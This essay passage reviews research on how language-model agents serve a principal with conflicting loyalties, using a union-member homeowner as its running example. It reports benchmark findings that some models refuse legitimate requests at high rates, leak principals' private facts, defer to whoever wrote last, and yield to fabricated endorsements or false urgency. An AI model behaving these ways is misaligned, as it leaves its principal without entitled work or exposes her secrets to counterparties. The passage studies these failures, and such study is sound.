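Knowing the other side's reasons is a related influence. Mutz (2002), in *Cross-cutting Social Networks*, used a laboratory experiment to support the claim that exposure to opposing views makes people more tolerant. The exposure changed how people regarded their opponents. An agent can read every argument from both groups in a few seconds, but it might summarise the association's case perfectly and still vote exactly as it would have without reading it.

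#### Ambivalence

An agent shares only part of the mechanism that restrains people. A voter who rates both candidates 9 and a voter who rates both 5 have the same net stake, zero, so an agent that works only from net stakes will treat them alike, although Mutz's formula gives them very different scores. Her results don't establish that strong feelings matter in themselves, because a high score also requires similar ratings, and a person who sees little difference between the candidates has little reason to vote anyway.

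A developer could build a substitute by having the agent calculate the score and consult its principal whenever the score is high. The agent would then consult the worker who cares a great deal about both the line and her street, but not a member who cares about neither.

A language model might also behave as if it were ambivalent without any such rule. Ambivalent people tend to change their evaluations, and a model can give different answers to the same ballot. Random variation would look much the same, so a researcher would have to check whether the agent's votes vary more for the worker than for an indifferent member with an equally small net stake.

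#### Fear of social cost

Mutz's evidence suggests that people hold back mainly because they fear social disapproval. An agent lacks this motive because the association can't snub it socially. But the agent can estimate what the worker is likely to lose, and evidence from the European Parliament suggests that such calculation alone could lead to considerable withdrawal.

The substitute is unlikely to match the human response in a secret ballot. Mutz's conflict-avoiders were less inclined to vote even though nobody would see their choice, whereas an agent that expected no penalty would vote. To copy the human response, the agent would have to foresee a neighbour later asking the worker how she voted, which would force her to tell the truth or lie. When she sets up the agent, she is unlikely to mention that this prospect discourages her from voting, and she may not know it herself.

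Developers train many models to please the person they are talking to, so such a model may avoid offending whoever wrote to it last, whether that is the worker or a union organiser. Fear of social cost restrains a person because she has lasting ties to both groups. Deference to the latest message doesn't give either group the same lasting influence over the model.

#### Dissonance

Language models may have something like this, but it would push them toward one side, as writing essays did to GPT-4o in the experiment by Lehr and colleagues. If the worker's agent spent the morning drafting a leaflet for the union and voted in the association's ballot that afternoon, a similar shift would make it favour the line more than her interests justify. The shift in GPT-4o was larger when it was nominally allowed to choose which essay to write, so an agent that decided for itself which group's work to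 do first might shift more than one that followed her instructions.

This is an extrapolation, because GPT-4o argued for one position and had no competing loyalty. One could also object that models are sensitive to irrelevant details of a prompt. To address both concerns, a researcher could have copies of the agent write a leaflet for the union, a leaflet for the association, or something unrelated, and then give them all the same ballot. The researcher should also test small changes in wording. If these shift the vote as much as writing the leaflet does, there is no reason to attribute the shift to dissonance.

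Memory would determine how long any such shift lasted. A person who has talked herself into a position still holds it after the conversation ends. A model loses the shift if it starts a new conversation without a record of the old one, but an agent that writes "the user strongly supports the line" in its notes could carry a temporary shift into every later vote.

#### Limited attention

People have limited time, and a cross-pressured person can easily spend it on something else. Even professional legislators run short of time. In Font's model, the predicted rate of being present without voting rose from 4 percent for the least senior MEPs to 8 percent for the most senior, and she suggests that senior members miss votes because they have more institutional duties.

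An agent largely escapes this limit on routine work, but it still needs some of the worker's attention, which is as scarce as before. If it asks her how many shifts quiet is worth to her, she may change the subject, as Lazarsfeld's voters did. The agent will then have to decide based on whatever she told it when she set it up, perhaps years before anyone proposed a line near her house.

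## How language-model agents behave when several parties press them

The worker's agent may not calculate her interests. Deployed agents are language models, which developers train first to continue human writing and then to give responses that people rate highly. This training could leave unintended habits, such as agreeing with whoever is speaking, avoiding controversy, or compromising between two sides. If so, an agent might respond to its principal's divided loyalties much as a person would, even if it feels nothing and her interests clearly favour one side.

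Several benchmarks from 2026 place models between parties who want different things. The benchmarks differ in whom the agent serves, which affects how well their results apply to an agent whose single principal belongs to two groups.

### Giving way and refusing

PrincipalBench, which Li and Shi built around cases like the used-car sale, consists of 75 multi-turn conversations. The agent has a briefing from its principal, including facts it must keep private, and talks to another model playing the counterparty. In the car sale, a failing agent may reveal the owner's minimum price before accepting the low offer, and may add that she seems motivated to sell, which weakens her position even if this deal falls through. Other conversations test whether the agent still carries out its principal's harmless requests, so a model can't do well by refusing everything.

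Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 of the conversations under three sets of standing instructions. Nine models failed at most 19.5 percent of the time. GLM-4.6 failed 46 percent of the time, GPT-5-mini 54 percent, GPT-5 71 percent and Qwen3.5-27B 75 percent. The last three seldom leaked anything. They mostly failed by refusing legitimate requests, and did so even more often on 24 new conversations:

| Models | Conversations | Refused a legitimate request | Leaked a private fact |
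|---|---|---|---|
| Nine with few failures | Original 36 | 14% | 12% |
| Nine with few failures (results for seven) | New 24 | 9% | 18% |
| Three with most failures | Original 36 | 67% | 3% |
| Three with most failures | New 24 | 82% | 1% |

Capitulation differs from side-taking, though the two can look alike, because a person who takes a side has some tie to it. The agent in the car sale owes the buyer nothing and would presumably have given way just as easily to a different buyer. The order in which the parties press an agent can distinguish the two. If a union organiser and the association's secretary both write to the worker's agent before a ballot, an agent that has taken the union's side backs the union whoever writes last, while one that capitulates backs whoever wrote most recently.

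Cross-pressured people withdraw because the choice is hard or because any vote will displease someone. Over-refusal can look like withdrawal, but the refusing models also turned down requests that involved no such choice, such as summarising the principal's own notes. Li and Shi did not give the same models ordinary requests with no counterparty present, so these models may simply refuse often. An agent with that habit would fail a renter as often as it failed the worker, so its refusals would not be evidence about the worker's conflict.

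### Deference to the current speaker

Li and Shi attribute leaks and capitulation to how developers train models to be helpful. Human raters tend to reward a model for going along with the person it is talking to, who is normally its user. When the model talks to a car buyer instead of its user, the same tendency benefits the buyer.

This is plausible, but PrincipalBench doesn't test it. A direct test would compare versions of one model with and without that training. Deference also can't easily explain the three worst models, which mostly refused people they were supposed to help. Li and Shi attribute those refusals to safety training.

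One of Li and Shi's smaller experiments suggests that some models also lose track of who is speaking. They prompted the agent to treat the counterparty as an unverifiable stranger. In 12 conversations designed to expose the prompt's side effects, the agent wrongly refused its own principal nine times. Wrong refusals fell to three when each message had a one-line label identifying the sender as the principal or a third party. The worker's agent would need similar labels, because it reads messages from her and from both of her groups.

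#### The trade-off between leaking and refusing

An agent selling a car can protect the owner's minimum price by refusing to discuss price, but then it can't sell the car. If it answers freely, it will sometimes tell the buyer too much. Li and Shi tried to reduce both leaks and refusals with better prompts, with training that made small models imitate a better-behaved one, and with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that score well. One of the models trained by imitation leaked and refused less than it had before training, but the differences were small enough to be chance. No version both leaked little and seldom refused, and Li and Shi concluded that the trade-off is structural.

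They also point to a similar case at Anthropic. The training of Claude Opus 4.7 included practice in business and in resisting adversarial agents, and Anthropic found that this practice had contributed to dishonesty. Leaving it out of Opus 4.8's training restored the model's honesty but made it easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

*Loyal Agents* casts doubt on the claim that the trade-off is structural. In the half of its test, LoyalAgent-Bench, that concerns private information, an opponent model that has never seen the principal's briefing reads the agent's reply and tries to reconstruct her secrets. During training, the agent receives the reward

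R = U − 0.5L,

where U measures progress on the principal's task and L is the share of her private information that the opponent recovers, with serious secrets counting for more. An agent that refuses to do anything useful leaks nothing but also earns nothing.

After a small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained this way, its refusals of legitimate requests on PrincipalBench fell from 45 to 12 in 108 runs, while its leaks went from 13 to 11. The drop in leaks could easily be chance, but the model became far more helpful without leaking more, so the trade-off between helpfulness and leaks is not a hard limit for a small model that starts out refusing often.

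The other half of LoyalAgent-Bench measures whether an agent makes the right decision when someone has slipped manipulative material into its information, such as fabricated endorsements or false urgency. The table gives the results for both halves, with results after training in brackets.

| Model | Private information recovered | Right decision despite manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11% | 88% |
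| GPT-5.5 | 19% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% (6%) | 59% (71%) |
| Marin-8B | 57% (13%) | 52% (80%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 58% (19%) | 54% (66%) |

A union organiser who sent made-up endorsements to the worker's agent the night before a ballot would be using the second kind of pressure. After training, the models failed mainly by drawing the wrong conclusion from genuine evidence, rather than by giving way to pressure.

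Training Qwen3-4B on mathematics did not make it reliably more loyal, and in one version its results on both halves of the test got worse. These habits therefore seem to depend on what developers train for, and they can change between releases. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was among the nine better models on PrincipalBench, while its later Qwen3.5-27B had the highest failure rate.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* also criticises tests in which a model plays the counterparty, because the result depends on which model is used. Li and Shi's figures support this. One of their trained agents failed 33 of 108 runs against Claude Sonnet, 38 against GPT-5 and 49 against Gemini 3 Flash. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* instead fixes in advance how the counterparty's offers respond to what the agent does and reveals.

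### Following a stated ranking

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on Muses-Bench, their benchmark for agents with several users. When users' instructions conflict, the benchmark weights the users by rank, which amounts to a strict priority order. If the chief executive ordered a project halted, a model that proposed continuing at half speed would be wrong. The benchmark therefore measures obedience to a stated rule and doesn't let the model decide for itself how to weigh the users' interests.

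Conflict still made most models less accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out users' instructions correctly 94 percent of the time when the instructions agreed and 87 percent when they conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86 to 62 percent, and GLM-5.3, the best model overall, from 94 to 91 percent. Conflict may simply make the task harder, because the model must also work out which instructions to drop. This is a simpler explanation than the half-hearted effort of a person under cross-pressure, which the drop could resemble.

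In another Muses-Bench test, the agent must guard confidential records, such as salaries, while several users ask for them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for privacy but only 60 for helping people who were entitled to the information. GLM-5.3 scored 98 and 93, which is more evidence that an agent can guard secrets without refusing nearly everyone. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of questions to 91 by the tenth, so a group that kept writing to the worker's agent might eventually get something the agent refused at first.

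Models follow priorities less reliably when there are more levels. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 12 levels of priority, and leading models passed only about 40 percent of the tasks. One mistake fails a whole task. Each coding task contains six style instructions that take priority over others, so a model that followed each one 86 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 40 percent of these tasks. But changing only how the prompt wrote the priorities lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than eight points. Even if the worker told her agent exactly how much each membership mattered to her, the agent might not apply those weights consistently.

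### Which instruction came first

The worker probably won't rank her memberships, so the order in which she happens to mention them could matter, as Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found in *Position, Role or Label?* using a benchmark called WhoWins. They gave 14 open-weight models incompatible instructions, such as two rules for capitalising the names in a data file. They kept the wording the same but varied the order of the instructions and where each one appeared.

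When two conflicting instructions appeared in the same message, models followed the first in 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed either, depending on the model and its settings. When the same instructions arrived in separate messages, that share was 23 to 63 percent, and most models followed the later one more often.

These were instructions for routine software tasks, such as which tool to use first or where to save a file, so the results are only weak evidence of how agents handle loyalties. Still, if the worker's profile reads "union member, homeowner", an agent with the same habit would favour the union because it is listed first. If she added her association membership in a later message, the agent might favour the association instead. In a single ballot, either result would look like taking sides, but swapping the two entries would reveal the effect of their order.

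She might never think to do that, because the agent probably wouldn't mention the conflict. In a keyword search, at most 3 percent of the replies that followed one of two instructions flagged the conflict or hedged. WhoWins, like the Erie County study, is also limited by the lack of a middle option. The models couldn't make a name in a data file follow two capitalisation rules at once, and the voters had no candidate between Roosevelt and Willkie.

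### Two agents that meet in the middle

Negotiations have middle options, and agents sometimes settle on them. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), models bargained over the gap between the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept. As buyers, OpenAI's o3 captured 44 to 50 percent of that gap and Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 42 to 48 percent, depending on the price range. Two opponents of similar skill can end up near the middle even when each is trying to win rather than compromise. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash captured only 17 to 30 percent.

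The terms of a deal may only weakly reflect the parties' interests. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could work out what the other side valued but seldom used it to their advantage. Their final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers rather than on how much each side valued each issue. A union's agent could therefore shift the result by opening with an inflated demand, even if its members' needs had not changed.

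Cooperative tasks give agents more reason to accommodate each other. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) adapted a game that 764 people had already played. Two players each choose one of nine positions, where higher positions bring more reward and more danger. The pair occupies the midpoint of the two choices and shares the result equally. The agents were copies of Llama-3.3-70B instructed to be cautious, neutral or bold. When cautious and bold agents were paired, they moved toward each other, as the human players had.

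People responded to their partner's previous move, but the agents showed no detectable response of this kind. Okada and colleagues also estimated how much weight each player gave to the partner's outcome, and for 42 percent of the agents it was zero or negative. Playing alone, cautious agents chose an average position of 3.1 and bold agents 7.2, so the halfway point was about 5.1. Cautious–bold pairs settled at 5.9, on the more rewarding side of that point, so at least part of the apparent compromise was a move toward higher rewards.

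In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), agents representing groups with separate payoffs made no concessions when they voted. A model played three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative picked a plan from a list of four, and any of the three could veto it. They rejected all 83 plans in which one group would have lost points and approved all 37 that helped everyone.

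The proposers rarely sought common ground either. Two of the four plans helped everyone, so a random choice would have produced about 30 such proposals in 60 games. The proposers made six, even though the prompt reminded them that they needed three yes votes. When Ali showed them how many groups would gain under each plan, the number rose to 31. A trading agent has reason to look for solutions that serve both of the worker's loyalties, such as the disused freight corridor, but these agents often overlooked such a solution when it was among the listed options.

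### One model with two sides to serve

None of these studies isolates a pull toward the middle, though two others come closer because they give a single model both sides of a conflict. In the first, *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) told five small and mid-sized models to be two opposed characters at once, such as a conservative and a progressive or a buyer and a seller, with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them. The models then answered ordinary questions, and another model classified the answers.

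In 45 percent of the answers, the model took one character's side. In 30 percent it blended the two characters' positions into one, in 23 percent it presented them separately, and in 2 percent it refused. Models blended positions much more often in some kinds of conflict than in others. The published counts imply that they did so about half the time when they had to be both a precise statistician and a plain speaker, but only about 8 percent of the time when they had to be both buyer and seller. An explanation can be plain and still include a number, so one answer can partly satisfy both characters. But a price that is better for the buyer is worse for the seller, and the models seldom chose a price in between, although such prices were available.

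About 35 percent of the blended answers leaned toward one character, or 54 percent when a second model scored them. In the buyer–seller pair, 62 percent leaned toward the buyer. The order of the characters mattered much less overall than the order of instructions did in WhoWins, but answers in the buyer–seller pair leaned further toward the buyer when the prompt named the buyer first.

The remaining blends near the midpoint are weak evidence of a habit of moderation. Two of the three prompt versions told the model to answer as one person who was both characters, so a blended answer may simply follow that instruction. The models also had nothing at stake. To show such a habit, Lee and colleagues would have needed cases where the model stayed in the middle even though one side clearly mattered more.

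The second study does specify how much each side gains. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, asked models to pick one of five options for two users who had rated all of them. In one case, the first user rated option C at 1 and option D at 4, while the second rated C at 9 and D at 4. Option C has the higher total, 10 against 8, but its lowest rating is 1, compared with 4 for D. When the users let the model decide how to weigh their ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol chose C and Claude Sonnet 5 chose D.

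Du repeated this with 600 sets of random ratings and 600 sets taken from real film ratings, without telling the models how to combine the users' preferences. The table shows how often each model chose the option best for the less satisfied user, among the cases where it made a choice.

| Model | Random ratings | Film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 73% |
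| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 41% | 39% |

Claude Sonnet 5's choices on the film ratings are the best candidate for a pull toward the middle, because the model often gave up total satisfaction to avoid a lopsided result. The tendency isn't very stable, though, as Claude changed its choice in 20 percent of cases when Du ran an identical prompt twice on some of the random ratings. A concern for fairness between two people would also explain the pattern. Consistent with this explanation, *Fair Agents* (2026) cites a comparison by Uchoa and colleagues in which mediation by language models could favour marginalised groups, while formal voting rules tended to maximise total satisfaction. Some designers explicitly ask for compromise. The mediators in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) are told to help both sides reach an agreement, so any compromise they produce follows from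 their instructions.

In another condition, Du told the models to consult the user if reasonable methods would lead to different choices. When the two methods led to different choices, the models almost never chose for the users, but explained what each method would select and asked which to use. When both users had the same favourite, the models recommended it in 83 to 100 percent of cases. Unlike the refusals in PrincipalBench, this restraint depended on whether there was a conflict, but it came from an instruction that the worker could also give her own agent.

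Fairness between two users is a poor guide to one person's loyalties. Suppose the worker's agent treated her union membership and her home as two users and tried to make the worse-off one as well off as possible. With linear interests and a union weight of 0.55, it would choose the size of line at which

0.55x = 0.45(1 − x),

which gives x = 0.45. If her job became much more important to her and the union weight rose to 0.8, the agent would choose 0.2. It would back less track because she had more to gain from it.

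## How language models weigh conflicts and represent people with mixed loyalties

Du gave the models a numerical rating for every option. The worker's agent will have no such ratings for her shifts and her quiet street, so it must judge how much each one matters. It must also work out who she is from whatever description it has. A mistake there could do more harm than misjudging how much something matters to her, because an agent that knows about only one of her loyalties has nothing to weigh against it.

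### One kidney, two patients

A kidney can go to only one patient, so choosing who gets it forces a trade-off. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave such choices to nine language models, all now well behind the best: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each question described two patients by age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Nine of the 14 questions varied a single attribute, and the other five set attributes against each other. Each model answered the full set 60 times, in the question order used for people in an earlier study.

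The people gave the less common answer to a question 17.31 percent of the time, while the models gave theirs between 0.24 percent (Llama 3.3 70B) and 6.19 percent (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of the time. But the human figure measures disagreement between people, each of whom may have felt sure. Asking one model 60 times is more like asking one person 60 times. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people may query a single deployed model repeatedly, so its answers should reflect the range of human judgement. The worker's agent acts only for her, so it matters more whether it hesitates where she would.

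A second version of the test came closer to measuring that because it let people and models flip a coin instead of choosing. People did so at a fairly even rate across the questions, while the models rarely did. Among the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped most often, though still much less than people. Dickerson and colleagues also tried other wordings for this option, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information". These changed how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash declined to choose, but indecision stayed rare.

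Several models also based their choices on one attribute. In another experiment, 289 people and the models compared eight patients in every possible pairing. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and was either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the one who rarely drank. People usually put age first too, but they could still prefer an older patient to a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer.

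Dickerson and colleagues compare the models' behaviour to a strict priority order, like that of an agent that always puts the union first. The choices fit that description, but they also fit a weighted sum. Suppose a model gives youth a weight of 0.6, light drinking 0.25 and good health 0.15. Youth outweighs the other two combined, so the model picks the younger patient every time. A researcher could distinguish the two explanations by shrinking the age gap from 40 years to one and checking whether the model still picks the younger patient regardless of drinking and health. Similarly, an agent that has never sided with the association may still give it some weight, because it may only have seen ballots on which the worker's job mattered more.

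Training can make models hesitate, but mostly in the wrong cases. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller open models on 3,960 decisions made by 132 people. None had flipped the coin before training, and all did so fairly often afterwards. More than 60 percent of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip in more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had.

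Some of this error was probably unavoidable, because the training examples described the patients but not who was deciding, so a model couldn't learn from them that one person agonises over dependents and another doesn't. Models that were shown a few of one person's earlier decisions still failed to recover that person's preferences. A developer could therefore probably train the worker's agent to hesitate more often, but it might consult her about ballots she finds easy and vote without asking on the ones that trouble her.

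### When a model declines to choose

Other conflicts do leave models undecided. Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025), in *Are We Aligned?*, asked models to choose between values that can clash in the design of AI systems for medicine, banking, marketing and streaming. When fairness conflicted with privacy, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Microsoft's Phi-4 expressed no clear preference in more than half of their responses. All three were among the eight models that had answered most consistently in a preliminary test, so general randomness probably doesn't explain their indecision. In other conflicts, they consistently put safety ahead of human autonomy and transparency.

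Gemini 2.0 Flash took part in both studies, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. The questions also differ. A kidney question gives facts about each patient, while "fairness against privacy" doesn't specify how much of either is at stake, so declining to choose is reasonable. A model that expresses no preference also avoids making a decision, whereas a coin flip still gives the kidney to one of the patients. Developers may also have trained the models to treat both fairness and privacy as important. Neither study varied these features one at a time, so we can't say which matters most.

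If the first explanation is right, the worker's agent may hesitate when she asks whether jobs matter more than neighbourhoods, but not when it votes on a ballot that specifies a route and a number of jobs. Yamani and colleagues found a related change. The models tended to favour fairness and privacy over performance when asked directly, but when they ranked specific software requirements, performance came first or second in three of the four settings.

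The kidney questions also offered no compromise. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a compromise to each of 307 dilemmas, along with a "reframed" option that changed the terms of the conflict. When a person had written the added options, people chose the compromise in about 35 percent of dilemmas, and 15 models chose it in 26 percent on average. When GPT-5 had written them, the figures were 38 percent for people and 52 percent for the models.

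Models will therefore often take a middle option when they have one, but the wording seems to affect them much more than it affects people. The comparison is imperfect because the two authors wrote options for different dilemmas. Still, people took the middle option at nearly the same rate in both sets, so the dilemmas probably don't explain the difference. If the city used a language model to draft its proposal for a shorter line, the worker's agent might support it more readily than the same proposal in a planner's words.

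### Priorities that shift with the setting

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, express the same values in the abstract and in specific conflicts. The models first completed a standard questionnaire about ten human values. They then responded to stories in which two values clashed, such as one about a dam that would give one country control over energy but damage the environment of the countries downstream. GPT-4o scored how strongly each response expressed each value.

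Benevolence (care for the people one deals with often) and tradition both had a higher priority in the stories than in the questionnaire for all ten models. Universalism (concern for everyone and for nature) had a lower priority in eight. When the team added an urgent deadline and forbade compromise, security rose in all ten models, while tradition fell in nine and lost much of what it had gained.

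An agent might therefore tell the worker that it gives great weight to the good of the whole city, but favour her neighbours once a ballot names their street. A union organiser who calls the vote urgent could also shift the agent's priorities toward security without adding any fact about the line. Whether this helped the union would depend on whether the message made the agent think of job security or street safety.

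These shifts are relative, and they depend on comparing a questionnaire with free responses that another model scored. People aren't very consistent across such formats either. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.32 between the values models declare and the values they express in specific decisions, compared with 0.41 for people.

Assigned roles had a more consistent effect. In a dispute over government surveillance, for example, the same model might argue as a security official, as a civil-rights activist, or from no particular position. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest under the role that favoured it, lowest under the opposing role, and in between under the neutral prompt. This effect is useful when the role is right, but if the agent's instructions open with "You represent a transport worker", they may bias it toward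 the union before it reads the ballot.

Some models may have no stable priorities to shift. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports that five widely used models, when asked which of two moral violations was worse, often made choices that fitted no single ranking. An agent with this problem might put the worker's job ahead of her house, her house ahead of her friendships on the street, and those friendships ahead of her job. No fixed set of weights produces such choices, so the agent's vote would depend on which two considerations the ballot mentioned.

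It might also overlook minor considerations, such as the worker's wish to be able to face her neighbours. According to *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), models draw on a narrower set of values than people do when explaining moral judgements, and the gap is widest in ambiguous cases.

### Members who don't fit the type

When a language model represents a person with mixed loyalties, it can also leave out one of those loyalties entirely. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, studied what they call incongruous personas, in which one trait makes another less likely, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. They took the combinations from American survey data and asked seven models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2, to write statements that such a person would agree with. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement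 supported the opinion in the prompt. The table gives the average share of statements that did.

| Subject of the opinion | Usual combination | Unusual combination |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 82.8% | 78.1% |

The average drop is 9.7 percentage points. Although the prompts stated the opinion outright, a model told to write as a conservative who favours a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants sometimes wrote a statement calling for stricter enforcement. Many people hold such mixed views. Liu and colleagues calculate that 44.5 percent of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most associated with the other side.

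These models are now outdated, and GPT-3.5-Turbo already had almost no gap on race and none on gender, though it fell from 100 to 83.5 percent on politics. More recent work suggests the problem persists in small models. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) had three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters predict a person's survey answers from that person's background. On politics, all three initially got exactly 13.8 percent of the answers right, which suggests they gave much the same answers whoever the person was. A training method designed to preserve unusual traits, combined with several turns of dialogue, raised this to 48 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 31 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B.

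Language models can stereotype people when they have to fill gaps in a description. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) described real survey respondents to Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models by characteristics such as age, education, region and politics, and had the models answer as those people. Political views explain about 10 percent of the variation in Americans' real attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5 percent and up to 67 percent. The larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one, and none predicted individuals' answers better than a table of what people with the same characteristics usually say.

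The two errors call for different precautions. If the worker's profile says that she opposes track on her street, a current model will probably keep to that, given how readily the ten models in the value-conflict study adopted assigned roles. If the profile says only that she belongs to the union, the model will likely assume she shares the union's views on everything else. A model may also refuse to play a union member who opposes the track. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that models sometimes refused to play a persona because they judged it contradictory.

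### How the wording of a profile hardens it

A profile can exaggerate a loyalty even when every line in it is true. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) built agents from the answers of real respondents to a 2020 American election survey. Each agent's private instructions described its demographics, interests and views. They also included lines such as "You are a strong Democrat" and a list of people and groups the agent loved or hated. The researchers then removed the partisan lines one layer at a time and measured what changed.

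With the full description, the gap between agents' warmth toward their own party and toward the other was about 15 points larger, on a 100-point scale, than among the real respondents. Removing the loves and hates from the description reduced the gap to the survey's level but did not change the agents' views of their opponents' character. Every Democratic agent still called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean. Those views softened only when the line naming the agent's party was also removed.

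On a simulated social network, agents with full descriptions followed almost nobody from the other party. Removing the lines about party and about loves and hates brought the share of cross-party ties much closer to the 21.5 percent found among American state legislators on Twitter. The agents were still political, since their descriptions kept their general ideology and most important issues. Removing the same lines only from the agents' public biographies made little difference. The main results came from GPT-4o mini, and the pattern held in three other models, including GPT-5.4 mini.

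Michailidis and colleagues suggest that salience may be the cause. Surveys record people's positions but often not how much they care about them, and in a prompt each position becomes a standing instruction. The transport worker may have joined the union because the form was in her starter pack. Her agent would probably act differently on "You are a union member" than on "She pays her dues and last went to a meeting three years ago".

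Adding more facts about her won't necessarily help. When the researchers told half the agents that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it, political polarisation didn't change. As the researchers removed political lines, the agents began to divide over soccer. But unlike soccer, which has no bearing on party politics, the worker's house bears directly on the line. The experiment therefore suggests that unrelated details are unlikely to dilute a loyalty, but it doesn't show that an agent would ignore a second, opposed one.

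*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) proposes giving each simulated person some issue positions that differ from their party's, so party affiliation no longer determines every answer. This could make a simulated population more realistic. It wouldn't help the worker, because the method draws those differences from a general distribution, and her agent needs to know where she differs from her party.

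### Losing the conflict before weighing it

Suppose the agent treats the worker as a typical union member. With squared losses and a union weight of 0.55, an agent that knew both her loyalties would back a line of 0.55. The agent that sees only a union member gives her house no weight, so it backs the full plan. It may calculate perfectly and would moderate if it saw a reason to, but it left out the cross-pressure when it formed its picture of her.

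The error is harder to see when interests are linear, because both agents back the full plan and differ only in how hard they work for it. The agent that treats her only as a union member works as hard as it would for a renter who cares only about the line, which is up to ten times as hard as an agent that knows about the house. It might write letters, sign petitions and speak at hearings in her name for a plan she only just prefers. It would also see no reason to consult her, since it doesn't know that her interests conflict.

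An observer could easily mistake this for side-taking, but an agent that takes sides has the association on record and disregards it. Telling an agent to weigh both loyalties equally may correct side-taking, but it does nothing if the agent has recorded only one. The worker could check by asking what she stands to lose from the line. If the answer leaves out her house, the problem is how the agent represents her. The question might also prompt the agent to include something it would otherwise have missed, so she should look at its record of her first.

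The one-sided survey answers that Rennard and Xypolopoulos collected suggest that a language model may reduce a person with mixed loyalties to one side, even when the profile names both groups. How often a working agent would do this is uncertain.

### What a longer record adds

An agent that has handled the worker's correspondence for years would have much more information than a list of her memberships, including her complaints about construction noise. Whether models use such detail is in dispute. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes earlier work by Park and colleagues, who built agents from real people's interviews and survey answers. On a general social survey, these agents scored 86 percent, where 100 percent means predicting people's answers as well as those people reproduced them when asked again. Agents given only demographics scored 74 percent.

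Other studies have found less benefit. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), agents with rich personal data were only slightly more accurate than those with demographics alone (0.907 versus 0.892 for one outcome), and still seemed to rely on demographics. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) found that a free-text description made some models better and others worse at reproducing differences between parties. It also notes that a longer history can improve predictions about individuals without improving those about groups. The worker needs good predictions about an individual, so the study by Park and colleagues is the more encouraging precedent for her.

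The form of the record may matter as much as its length. Michailidis and colleagues expect interviews to distort people less than surveys do, because interviewees bring up what matters to them. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, used long interview-style life stories to simulate Democrats and Republicans, and matched real partisans' views of each other up to 87 percent more closely than earlier methods. They generated the stories with models that had not had chat training, which they say reduces variety. The people in the stories were invented, so the study tested how well simulated groups match real ones, not whether an agent would represent a particular person faithfully.

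Models also infer more about people than the evidence supports. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) measured how often 12 models did this and found a rate of 44.8 percent for users who fit a stereotype and 37.0 percent for users who went against one. The rate was higher for stereotypical users in all 12 models. Evidence that the worker is atypical might therefore make an agent somewhat more careful, though it would still often infer too much.

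A long record of someone with two loyalties will also contain contradictions. The worker may tell her agent in March that she wants more track and in May that she wants a quiet street. A memory system that keeps only her latest preference would discard the first, although she still holds both. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tested whether agents recognise such conflicts, keep both sides and ask for missing information, and found that they had difficulty at several stages.

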